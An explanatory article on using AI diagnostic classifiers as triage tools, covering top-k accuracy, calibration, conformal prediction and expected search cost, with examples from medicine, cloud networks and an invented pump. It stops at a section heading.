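# AI diagnostic classifiers as triage tools: when a short list of candidate causes helps the operator and when it misleads

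## What does it mean to use a diagnostic classifier for triage?

A diagnostic classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of several named causes or conditions. The case may be a patient with a changing mole, a data network that has started losing traffic, or a pump that vibrates. The classifier uses evidence such as photographs, alarms, or sensor readings to score each cause, with higher scores for causes that fit better. Developers usually build such a model from past cases whose causes are known. Some newer tools are large language models that write a ranked list of causes without scores, but people can use the list in much the same way.

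The operator is the person who investigates the case and decides what to do, such as a physician, an engineer or a plant technician. Many diagnostic classifiers are wrong too often for an operator to act on their first answer without checking it. Such a classifier may still rank the true cause second or third, so the operator can start by investigating its top few candidates.

### A machine with twelve faults

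In an invented example, a large pump can fail in twelve ways, among them a worn bearing, a misaligned shaft and a blocked inlet. When the pump breaks down, a classifier uses the sensor readings to score each fault. The worn bearing gets 0.45, the misaligned shaft 0.25 and the blocked inlet 0.10, and the other nine share the remaining 0.20. The technician sees the top three, which make up the candidate list.

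To find out how good the classifier is, the maintenance team runs it on 100 old breakdowns that played no part in building it. In 60 of them the true fault has the highest score. In another 20 the true fault comes second or third, and in the last 20 it comes fourth or lower. The classifier's top-1 accuracy is therefore 60% and its top-3 accuracy 80%. In general:

top-k accuracy = (cases with the true cause among the k highest scores) ÷ (all cases)

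Top-k accuracy can only rise as k grows, and with twelve faults it reaches 100% at k = 12, so readers need to know both k and the number of categories to interpret it. They also need a baseline. Three of the twelve faults picked at random would include the true one 25% of the time. A fixed list of the three most common faults would do better, perhaps much better, without a model.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the candidate list contains the true cause. When the list always has three entries, coverage is the same as top-3 accuracy, here 80%. The two can differ when the list length varies from case to case, as it does under conformal prediction, which uses past labelled cases to build lists with a chosen average coverage.

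A classifier with an average accuracy of 60% may do much better on some faults than on others. A confusion matrix shows this variation in a table with one row for each true cause and one column for each cause the classifier named. Each cell counts the breakdowns with that combination. Suppose 20 of the 100 breakdowns were worn bearings, and the classifier named the bearing in 13 of them, the shaft in six and the inlet in one. The row shows that it recognises 65% of worn bearings. The column shows how often it is right when it names the bearing. If it named the bearing 26 times in all, it was right half the time. The technician needs the column, because they see the classifier's answer and don't yet know the true cause. The six worn bearings classified as shaft faults are also worth examining, because one underlying problem may produce both faults and make them hard to tell apart.

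The accuracy of real tools varies just as much between categories. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that works through emergency cases inside a simulated hospital record. Its accuracy averaged 88.9% across eight disease categories, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. When a calibrated classifier gives a fault a score near 0.45, that fault is the true one about 45% of the time. If the pump classifier were calibrated, its top score would average about 0.60 over many breakdowns, and its top three scores together would average about 0.80. A classifier can rank faults well and still be badly calibrated. One that always gave its first guess a score of 0.95 could have a top-1 accuracy of 60%, and a technician who read the 0.95 as a probability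 would stop looking too soon.

### Two senses of triage

In an emergency department, triage means deciding which patients need a doctor now and which can wait two hours. An operator facing forty open alarms at a plant has the same problem. A classifier can help by estimating how urgent each case is, and it may not need to identify the cause to do so.

"Triage" also means deciding which possible causes to check first once someone has picked up a case. For example, a technician with one broken pump and twelve possible faults wants to know where to start. The technician isn't deciding whether this pump matters more than another.

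Sorting patients and ordering the possible causes of one patient's illness get confused because one tool may do both. Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through the possible causes of a single patient's illness, and its developers will next test it on sorting patients in emergency waiting rooms, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). From here on, triage means ordering the possible causes within one case.

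### How accurate the tools are in 2026

The nearest real counterpart to the pump comes from a primary care clinic in Boston. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their complaint by text chat to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE then produced a list of possible diagnoses, which the clinician received before the visit. Eight weeks later, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. It was among AMIE's first three in 75% of cases and somewhere on the list in 90%. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) adds that it came first in 56%, and that the 90% refers to the first seven entries. The list may have influenced some of the clinicians' diagnoses, so the true figures could be a little lower.

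Scores are well below that in network operations. *NETCAUSE* (Chraim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a team at Amazon Web Services built to trace failures in a large cloud network. NetCause first learns from some 1,500 past incidents how faults spread from device to device. For a new incident, it deletes each earlier event from the record in turn, replays the rest through the learned model and measures how much the predicted course of the incident changes. It then ranks the events by the size of that change, largest first. Of 31 incidents whose true causes engineers had worked out, NetCause ranked a true cause first in 11 (35.5%), in the top two in 13 (41.9%) and in the top five in 17 (54.8%).

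If anything, those figures overstate the system's accuracy, because finding any one true cause counted as a hit and the average incident had 5.4 of them among about 67 candidate events. Five events drawn at random would include a true cause roughly 35% of the time. A simple rule that ranks events by their distance from the affected devices also included a true cause in its list of five in 17 of 31 incidents, although it ranked one first in only 6.5%. The learned model was much better at the first guess but no better with a list of five. A team that wants a short list and doesn't plan to act automatically on the first guess might have done nearly as well with the rule. It's hard to be sure with 31 incidents, since a single incident changes any of these scores by about three percentage points.

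Part of the difficulty comes from flaws in the evidence that no ranking method can fix. Monitoring systems delay some alarms and suppress others, and sometimes no signal records the original failure. When labelling the incidents, Chraim and colleagues settled for the most upstream signal available, which may itself have been a symptom.

In dermatology, the best tools are now about as accurate as fairly experienced physicians. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports on a study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology* that compared three AI models with 652 physicians. The 1,117 cases deliberately included rare and difficult lesions, and each answer had to be one of nine diagnostic categories. The strongest model, an image-only version of PanDerm, was right in 72.2% of cases. Physicians averaged 65.9%, ranging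 from 59.1% for those with under a year's experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) to 74.2% for those with more than ten years. An older type of neural network was right in 56.7%.

*Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that a version of PanDerm that also used ordinary photographs and patient details did worse than the version without them, scoring 66.3%. The investigators suspect that the close-up photographs it was trained on differed too much from the more distant ones in the test.

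The image-only model did far better than the physicians on the coarser question of whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups, was 0.82 against their 0.65, mostly because it cleared harmless lesions that physicians preferred to treat as suspect. The most experienced physicians still missed the fewest cancers. Skill at this question evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the nine-way one, or the reverse. A clinic deciding whom to see first asks something close to the benign-or-malignant question, whereas a physician with the patient in the room faces the nine-way one.

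Low accuracy is not inevitable. In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of physicians who question one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the scores were 80.3% and 46.8%. These were simulations built from written records, and specialists, who usually handle cases like the difficult ones, took no part. Even so, 83% accuracy with a single final answer is higher than the pump classifier's accuracy with three.

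The underlying language model accounts for most of that. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the hard cases with a short prompt and no panel, and that a later model, GPT-5.5, reached almost 87% inside the panel.

MAI-DxO also gathers its own evidence, which NetCause can't do. It starts from the patient's complaint, chooses questions and tests, and revises its list after each result. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the system, an early version reached 79.9% accuracy with questions and tests costing an estimated $2,397 per case, and 85.5% at $7,184 in a more expensive configuration.

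An older experiment shows the effect of evidence more directly, because the model stayed the same while the information grew. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 79 emergency patients at three points in their stay. It identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases with the information available at triage, and in 79.7% with the information available by admission to a ward or intensive care. Top-k accuracy therefore depends on both the classifier and the evidence it receives. Adding a sensor to the pump might help the technician as much as using a better model.

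### Why consult a tool that is often wrong

A first guess that is wrong in 40 breakdowns out of 100 is too unreliable to justify replacing parts automatically. Each wrong guess would mean an unnecessary new part and a pump that still doesn't run. If the technician checks before repairing, a wrong guess wastes only the check. The technician can then check the next candidates on the list, which include the true fault in second or third place in 20 of those 40 breakdowns.

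Chraim and colleagues treat accuracy on the first guess as a sign that a tool is ready for automation, and a correct answer among the first few guesses as a sign that it can bring a correct explanation to an engineer's attention. They consider at most five guesses because longer lists are of little practical use.

There is some direct evidence that an imperfect tool can help. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 37 readers, from trainees to specialists, each named the three diagnoses they thought most likely for photographs covering 128 skin conditions, with and without output from the PanDerm model. Their three included the true condition in 54% of cases without PanDerm and 63.4% with it. Libnanews reports that clinicians at the Boston clinic returned questionnaires for 60 visits. They had read AMIE's report before 44 of those visits and felt better prepared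 in 33 of the 44, though feeling prepared is a weaker result than diagnosing correctly.

A diagnostic classifier is worth consulting if the true cause is usually on its list, checking a candidate takes little effort and gives a conclusive answer, and the operator keeps looking when every candidate has been ruled out.

A longer list of guesses can still omit the true cause. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* compared four general-purpose chatbots with 17 dermatologists on nail disorders. The chatbots were right in 25% of cases with a single diagnosis and in 35% when their alternative diagnoses also counted, compared with 70.6% and 80.3% for the dermatologists. Counting the alternatives raised both groups' accuracy by about ten percentage points, but a physician who started from the chatbots' list would still have had only wrong diagnoses to consider in about two-thirds of cases.

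The checks matter as much as the list. Suppose the technician's inspection misses a fault one time in ten. The three checks then find the fault in 72 breakdowns out of 100 instead of 80. In the other eight, the technician has crossed off the true cause, which is worse than not having looked. Checks also vary widely in how long they take. Reading a gauge takes a minute, while opening the pump may stop production for a day, so following the list could be a poor choice when its top candidate requires opening the pump, even if the ranking is right. In medicine, a candidate can do harm before anyone checks it. One clinician in the AMIE study worried that seeing lymphoma among the possibilities had frightened a patient.

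In the other 20 breakdowns, the true fault is not among the three listed. If the checks are conclusive, they rule out all three, and the technician should then check the other nine faults and, after those, consider a fault the classifier has no label for. The danger is that the technician settles for the most plausible-looking of the three and replaces a sound bearing, when without a list they might have kept looking.

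## How is a short list made, and what does its guarantee mean?

The pump classifier's list of three missed the true fault in 20 breakdowns out of 100. If a maintenance team considers that too many, it can lengthen the list for every breakdown or let the length vary, so that the technician sees one fault when the sensor readings point clearly to it and five or six when they don't.

### Taking the k highest scores

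The simplest list consists of the k causes with the highest scores. To choose k, the team compares top-3 accuracy, top-4 accuracy and so on. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* that the user can't set the error rate in advance, only measure it for a given k. If a list of three includes the true cause in 80% of breakdowns and a list of four includes it in 91%, no fixed length gives 85%. The technician also gets three causes whether the top one scored 0.97 or all twelve candidates scored about the same, so the length of the list doesn't show how hard the case is.

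A fixed length also makes many lists longer than they need to be. For an experiment on human decision-making, Cresswell and colleagues used the same classifiers to build top-3 lists and variable-length lists, aiming for both kinds to contain the right answer equally often. When the task was to name the object in a photograph, the top-3 lists contained the right answer in 95.0% of cases, and the variable lists did so in 94.1% with an average of 1.68 entries. When the task was to identify the type of thing a name refers to, such as a person or a company, the figures were 98.3% for the top-3 lists and 98.2% for the variable lists, which averaged 1.82 entries. The difference in length was smaller when the task was to identify the emotion in a Reddit comment. There the variable lists averaged 2.49 entries and contained the right answer in 91.8% of cases, compared with 94.4% for the top-3 lists.

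### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The variable lists came from conformal prediction. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, needs a finished classifier and a set of labelled cases that played no part in training it. These are the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure, which comes down to three steps:

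1. For each calibration case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the true cause and subtract it from one. The result, here called the misfit, is large when the classifier was badly wrong.
2. Choose α, the share of misses you can tolerate. With n calibration cases, sort the misfits from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean "round up".
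3. For a new case, subtract the probability of every cause from one, and list each cause whose result is no larger than the threshold.

Suppose the team has 99 calibration cases and sets α at 0.1. Then (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit. If the threshold is 0.85, a cause needs a probability of at least 0.15 to get on the list. A new case with probabilities of 0.45, 0.25, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.04 for five causes gets a list of three. If the top cause had a probability of 0.90, it would be alone on the list. The list can also be empty, as when twelve faults all have probabilities of about 0.08. Developers can then add the top candidate.

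The true cause will be on the list in at least 90% of cases. If nothing sets the new case apart from the 99 old ones, the misfit for its still-unknown true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the misfits are sorted. It has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true cause makes the list. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new case. In general, if no two misfits are equal, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

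This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the method would list a random selection of causes, large enough to reach the target. A poor classifier therefore produces long lists, and a vendor's claim of 90% coverage is of little use without the average list length.

Defining misfit as one minus the probability gives the shortest lists on average, but coverage tends to be too low in hard groups of cases and too high in easy ones. An alternative called adaptive prediction sets adds causes from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least a threshold, which again comes from the calibration cases. With a threshold of 0.95, the five probabilities above would give a list of four causes, because the first three add up to only 0.88.

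### What the 90% applies to

The guarantee holds on average over many cases, and it requires the cases to be exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable when their order carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases.

A tool can meet its overall coverage target and still usually omit the true cause when that cause is rare. Suppose common causes account for 90% of cases, and the list contains the true cause in 98% of them. Rare causes account for the other 10%, and the list contains the true cause in only 18% of those. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, which meets a 90% target even though the list omits the true cause in 82% of cases with rare causes.

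The 90% also doesn't apply to the particular list in front of the operator. In *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records*, Bi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built lists from the incomplete records of 3,434 people in a Canadian research network who had Parkinson's disease, had one of a mixed group of atypical disorders, or were healthy. One procedure's lists included the correct category for 90.1% of test records overall. When the list contained only the atypical category, however, it was wrong in 180 of 298 records, or 60%, so a physician who assumed that list was 90% reliable would have been misled. The atypical group made up just 5% of participants, so even a small share of errors among everyone else outnumbered the correct answers.

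Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can, in general, guarantee 90% for every possible combination of symptoms or readings without further assumptions about the data.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that classified patients as having or not having chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. On test data from the original source, four models covered 92% to 98% of cases and the fifth covered 80%. On patients from a different hospital database, all five covered between 21% and 25%, while choosing one of the two categories at random would have covered half. The new patients were too different from the calibration cases for the counting argument to hold. The same could happen to the pump classifier after the plant replaces a sensor,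 so the team needs to keep measuring coverage while the tool is in use.

### Separate thresholds for rare causes

A team can protect rare causes by giving each cause its own threshold, calculated only from calibration cases with that cause. This guarantees class-conditional coverage, which means the list will include "worn bearing" in at least 90% of the breakdowns caused by a worn bearing, and the same holds for every other cause.

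Bi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with invented numbers. A record has a probability of 0.60 for Parkinson's disease, 0.30 for the atypical group and 0.10 for healthy, so the misfits are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. If the thresholds for the three categories are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.75, the list contains Parkinson's disease and the atypical group. The atypical group gets in because its threshold is more lenient.

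On the real records, the effect was large. Naming only the most probable category was right for 89.3% of all records but only 10.3% of the atypical ones. Labeling every record as Parkinson's would have been right 83.1% of the time. Lists made from the same model with separate thresholds included the atypical category for 98.1% of the atypical records and Parkinson's for 93.1% of the Parkinson's records. The lists averaged 1.85 entries out of a possible three.

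A more cautious procedure merged the lists from 21 versions of the analysis, each with different assumptions about the missing data. It covered every atypical record, but it also put the atypical category on 97.5% of all lists, so the category's presence on a list gives the physician almost no information.

The lists get much longer when there are many causes and most of them are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. With a 90% target, a cause needs at least nine calibration cases to have a usable threshold. With only eight, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight misfits, which doesn't exist, so the method has to put that cause on every list.

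*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports results for a classifier that identifies 1,081 plant species from photographs. With one threshold for all species, the lists averaged 1.57 entries, but coverage was below 50% for 421 species. With a separate threshold for each species, coverage was at least 50% for every species, but the lists averaged 780 entries.

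Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides each species' probability by how common the species is, then applies a single threshold. In the pump example, a fault with a probability of 0.45 that causes half of all breakdowns would score 0.9. A fault with a probability of 0.08 that causes one breakdown in a hundred would score 8, so it would go on the list first. For the plants, this method kept the guarantee of 90% average coverage and cut the number of species with coverage below 50% from 421 to 180, while the average list grew to only 2.57 entries. This method seems a good place to start, though 180 poorly covered species is still a lot.

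The other compromise takes a weighted average of the single threshold and each species' own threshold. Moving 1% of the weight to the single threshold shrank the average list from 780 entries to 7.6. The formal guarantee drops to 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

The team can also favour the causes it most wants to catch. Ding and colleagues gave extra weight to 33 species at risk of extinction. This raised coverage for those species and made the lists slightly longer, without visibly reducing coverage for the others. A plant could do the same for faults that start fires.

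How much a list's length matters depends on who reads it. In simulations by Ding and colleagues, an expert who always recognises the right species on a list did well with separate thresholds, but someone who picked an entry at random did badly. The simulations did not account for the effort of reading 780 names.

### Small calibration samples in medicine

Advocates of conformal prediction often stress that the guarantee holds for a calibration sample of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (December 2025) that this emphasis is misleading in medicine, where labelled cases are scarce.

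They argue that the 90% is an average over both the new cases and all the calibration samples the hospital might have collected. But a real hospital collects only one sample, sets its threshold once and applies it to patient after patient. If that sample happened to contain mostly easy cases, the threshold will be too low and coverage will stay below the target until someone recalibrates.

Kladny and colleagues showed this on microscope images of nine types of colon tissue. They drew many calibration samples of 10, 50 and 200 images and measured the coverage from each. Average coverage was above 90% at every sample size, as the theory requires. But 19% of the 10-image samples gave coverage below 85%, and this shortfall disappeared only with samples of 200.

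The theory already predicts this spread. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, long-run coverage for a fixed calibration sample of n cases follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee is the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail shows how often a calibration sample will give coverage well below that mean. For n = 10 and α = 0.1, the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, almost exactly what Kladny and colleagues observed. The chance falls to about 11% with 50 cases, 6% with 99 and 1.5% with 200. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

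A team can therefore calculate the risk before collecting any cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same distribution in reverse to find how many calibration cases a chosen level of confidence requires.

The team can also pick a stricter threshold. With 99 cases, using the 94th smallest misfit instead of the 90th gives a probability of about 94% that long-run coverage will be at least 90%, but it makes the lists longer. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, propose a correction of this kind, which gives a probabilistic guarantee for the one threshold actually in use. They tested it on numerical predictions, so it would need separate tests for diagnosis. Kladny and colleagues say their objection doesn't generally apply to some related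 methods, including risk-controlling prediction sets.

A stricter threshold can't make up for a very small sample. With ten calibration cases, even setting the threshold at the largest misfit gives only a 65% chance of reaching 90% coverage. To be 90% confident of reaching it, the team needs at least 22 cases or must list every cause. If each cause has its own threshold, each needs its own 22 cases, so a hospital with thousands of labelled records may still have too few of the disease it most fears missing. Kladny and colleagues are right that sample size matters a great deal, but their objection is weak against a tool with several hundred calibration cases for each threshold.

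### Lists designed for the decision that follows

An operator who has a list with good coverage must still decide what to do. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that prediction is almost never the end goal in practice, and that users usually want to control how prediction errors affect a decision.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, work out how to act on a list that misses the true cause with probability α. For each action, they take the worst loss among the listed causes. If an unlisted cause could lead to a greater loss, they add α times the difference:

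worst expected loss = worst listed loss + α × (worst unlisted loss − worst listed loss)

Wang and Dobriban's test on chest X-rays had four categories: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The harsher of their two loss tables assigns a loss of 100 to doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19, and a loss of 6 to ordering more tests for a healthy patient. Suppose the list contains only "normal". If the list is right, doing nothing has a loss of 0, so a rule that considers only the listed causes will always choose it. Wang and Dobriban's formula also counts the chance that the list is wrong. If the list omits the true category 10% of the time, doing nothing could have an average loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, compared with 6 for more tests, so the physician should order more tests. If the list omits it only 5% of the time, the average loss from doing nothing is at most 5, so doing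 nothing is the better choice.

Wang and Dobriban also take these losses into account when choosing which causes to list. Under the harsher losses, their method almost eliminated the worst mistakes in the X-ray test. Under the milder losses, it still made fewer of these mistakes than the rule that ignores unlisted causes, but its average loss was slightly higher.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, add an explicit limit on harm. They count how often a patient with a severe condition receives a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma, and penalise lists that lead to such actions. On COVID-19 X-rays, the rate of these errors was 4.68% with Wang and Dobriban's method and 0.54% with Li and Yu's. However, the average modelled loss tripled, from 0.391 to 1.181, because more patients received cautious and costly care. These results come from old images and assumed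 actions, so the effect on real patients is unknown.

Their lists were also longer, averaging 1.7 of four categories for the chest X-rays, 4.4 of five for an eye disease and 6.2 of eight for skin lesions. Li and Yu use the lists mainly to choose an action, so their length may not matter much. But a dermatologist who wanted to know where to look first would get little help from six candidates out of eight.

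The more useful idea for a hospital may be that the system certifies an error rate only when it has enough data to support it. Li and Yu had 42 calibration cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer that was rare in their data, and the system took no harmful action in any of them. It still did not certify an error rate below 5%, because after a correction for testing many candidate policies at once, zero errors in 42 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to 21.6%. Even without that correction, the upper limit would be about 7%. Certifying an error rate below 1% on the chest X-rays would have taken at least 1,233 severe cases without an error, and Li and Yu had 366.

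### Causes the classifier has no label for

None of these methods can list a cause that isn't among the classifier's categories. If the pump breaks down because of a thirteenth fault, the classifier still divides all of its probability among its twelve categories, and one of them may well get 0.9. A larger k or a more lenient threshold only adds more of those twelve to the list.

This limits coverage. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that coverage can't exceed one minus the probability that a new case has a previously unrecorded label. In their example, that probability is still one half after 100 cases, so coverage can't exceed 50% even though the target is 90%. Most machines and clinics will be far from this extreme, but smaller gaps are easy to overlook. If 5% of breakdowns have a cause outside the twelve, and the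 team leaves them out of its calibration cases because no label fits, a list with a measured coverage of 90% has a true coverage of 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%.

Xie and colleagues' remedy is to let the list include a "joker", a placeholder for any cause that hasn't occurred before. They include it when a test suggests that the new case is likely to have a new cause. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate the chance that their next observation will be a new species, based on the share of observations whose species has appeared only once. If four of 100 recorded breakdowns had a cause that never recurred, the next breakdown should have roughly a 4% chance of having a new one.

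With the joker, coverage can reach its target again if new causes keep appearing at the same rate as before. A technician who sees the joker on the list learns that the fault may have a new cause, but still has to find out what that cause is.

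## How much work should a short list save?

The work a short list saves depends on how many checks the technician would make without it and how many they make when it is wrong. A list that contains the true fault in 80% of breakdowns therefore doesn't save 80% of the work. A simple calculation gives a first estimate for the pump, but real breakdowns often violate its assumptions, and some of those violations make the list add work instead of saving it.

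### Counting checks

Assume that the pump has exactly one of its twelve faults and that the technician has no idea which. Every check takes equally long and shows for certain whether its fault is present. The technician checks for the faults in random order and, after ruling out eleven, still checks for the last one to confirm it. The true fault is then equally likely to be found on any of the twelve checks. With N possible faults, the average search takes (N + 1)/2 checks, which is 6.5 for the pump.

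Now give the technician a list of k = 3 faults to check first, again in random order. If the true fault is on the list, finding it takes (k + 1)/2 = 2 checks on average. If it isn't, the technician makes three fruitless checks and then needs an average of (N − k + 1)/2 = 5 more to search the other nine, which makes eight. With coverage q, the average over all breakdowns is:

expected checks = q × (k + 1)/2 + (1 − q) × (k + (N − k + 1)/2)

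At 80% coverage this gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 checks, about half of 6.5. The 20% of breakdowns that the list misses account for half of those 3.2 checks.

The list breaks even when 2q + 8(1 − q) = 6.5, which gives a coverage q of 25%. Three faults drawn at random from twelve would also include the true one 25% of the time. In general, the break-even coverage for a list of k faults out of N is k/N, so any list that beats chance saves some work for a technician who would otherwise search at random.

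The formula simplifies to (k + 1)/2 + (1 − q) × N/2, which makes it easier to choose a list length. Each extra entry adds half a check to the average, so it shortens the search only if it raises coverage by more than 1/N, or 8.3 percentage points for the pump. If a fourth entry raises coverage from 80% to 91%, the average falls slightly, to 3.04 checks. A fifth would have to cover nearly all of the remaining 9% to lower the average again. For lists whose length varies, k is the average length.

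The technician can average fewer than 3.2 checks by following the classifier's ranking. The true fault ranks first in 60% of breakdowns and second or third in 20%. If that 20% splits evenly between second and third, the average falls to 2.7 checks. *DiagEval* (2026), which describes a system that diagnoses unreliable verdicts in automated software tests, reports a similar effect. In 50 cases where one of the selected probes resolved the problem, random order took 2.00 probes on average, which matches the formula for a list of three. A language model's order took 1.60, and an order based on how much information each probe should yield took 1.48. Software ran these probes, and another 64 cases remained unresolved whatever the order.

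Comparing the classifier with random search also overstates its benefit, because most maintenance teams know which faults are common. If the three most common faults caused 60% of breakdowns, a fixed list of those three would cut the average to 4.4 checks. The classifier would account for the drop from 4.4 to 3.2, a little over a third of the total saving.

### Experts have less to gain

A technician who has worked on these pumps for years might find the fault in three checks on average. If this expert follows the list and then searches the other nine faults at random, the list breaks even when 2q + 8(1 − q) = 3, which gives a coverage q of about 83%. At the actual coverage of 80%, the expert needs 3.2 checks with the list instead of 3 without it, although the same list halves a novice's work.

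When the list fails, a sensible expert would go back to their own order and skip the faults already checked, rather than search at random. The list then adds at most three checks to any breakdown. If the missed breakdowns are no harder for the expert than the others, they take at most 3 + 3 = 6 checks on average, rather than 8. The overall average at 80% coverage is then 2.8 or less, and the break-even coverage falls to 75% or below.

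That may be too generous, since odd sensor readings could confuse the expert as well as the classifier. If the expert's own order of checks is no better than chance in the missed breakdowns, they take eight checks again and the break-even returns to 83%. So how much a list helps an expert depends heavily on whether the expert and the classifier make the same mistakes. A classifier that recognises faults the expert tends to overlook could be useful even with mediocre coverage.

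### Checks that take different amounts of time

Counting checks makes sense only if they take about equally long. For the pump, they might not:

| Fault | Probability | Minutes to check | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 0.45 | 90 | 0.005 |
| Misaligned shaft | 0.25 | 25 | 0.010 |
| Blocked inlet | 0.10 | 2 | 0.050 |

To find the quickest order, take any two neighbouring checks, A and B, and ask whether swapping them would help. If the true fault is neither A nor B, the swap makes no difference, because the technician does both checks or neither. If it is B, checking A first wastes A's checking time, c<sub>A</sub>. If it is A, checking B first wastes c<sub>B</sub>. On average, then, putting A first wastes p<sub>B</sub> × c<sub>A</sub> and putting B first wastes p<sub>A</sub> × c<sub>B</sub>, where the p's are the probabilities of the two faults. A should go first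 when:

p<sub>A</sub>/c<sub>A</sub> > p<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>B</sub>

The search is shortest on average when the operator checks candidate causes in descending order of each cause's probability divided by the time needed to check it. In any other order, some cause comes just before one with a higher ratio, and swapping the two shortens the expected search.

For the pump, that reverses the classifier's ranking, so the most probable fault, the worn bearing, should be checked last of the three. The technician spends an average of 104 minutes finding the fault or exhausting the list in the classifier's order, compared with 83 minutes in the order inlet, shaft, bearing.

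One of the best early checks may not be on the list. A half-closed valve with a probability of 0.04 wouldn't make the top three, but if checking it takes one minute, its ratio of probability to checking time is 0.04 per minute, which ranks it second overall. A tool that picks candidates by probability alone will leave such checks out, so the maintenance team may want to add quick ones by hand.

The rule requires calibrated scores, because the ratio depends on whether the first candidate is twice or twenty times as likely as the second, and a bare ranking doesn't show that. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 1996) shows that the time to repair a fault doesn't affect the order, because the technician has to repair the true fault whichever check comes first.

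An experiment with motorcycle mechanics suggests that experienced people don't follow the rule by instinct. Kalagnanam and Henrion (1988), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked two mechanics in what order they would check the possible causes of five engine problems, how likely each cause was, and how long it took to check. The researchers then compared each mechanic's order with the one the ratio gave from his own estimates. The ratio order was faster in seven of the ten comparisons and equal in the other three, and it cut expected time by 14% on average.

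The largest saving in minutes was for an engine that idled badly. One mechanic put an air leak third, although he thought it the most likely cause, at 53%, and no other check was quicker. Moving only that check to first place cut the expected time from 50 minutes to 32. Sorting by probability alone would have done just as well, so this case doesn't show the benefit of also considering how long each check takes.

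The ratio order kept its advantage when Kalagnanam and Henrion allowed for errors of up to a factor of about 2.5 in the estimates. But they calculated the savings and did not time any repairs. The mechanics may also have had other aims. One accepted the new order after an explanation, while the other rejected it because he preferred to follow the chain of cause and effect through the engine. The two also disagreed sharply about which causes were common, probably because dealerships see newer motorcycles than independent garages do. A classifier trained on one workshop's repairs could mislead mechanics at another for the same reason.

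Top-1 accuracy is an imperfect way to choose a classifier when the aim is a short search. *Pandora's Regret* (Flores, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) ranked nearly 600 image classifiers by the simulated cost of finding the true condition when conditions are checked in order of probability divided by cost. It then compared this ranking with others, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. For skin lesions, the correlation was 0.77 for a ranking by accuracy and 0.86 for one by the paper's own measure, which penalises a classifier for placing wrong conditions ahead of the true one. For retinal scans, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.90. A team that knows its own costs can skip these general measures and run the same simulation on its old cases.

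### Where the rule comes from and when it fails

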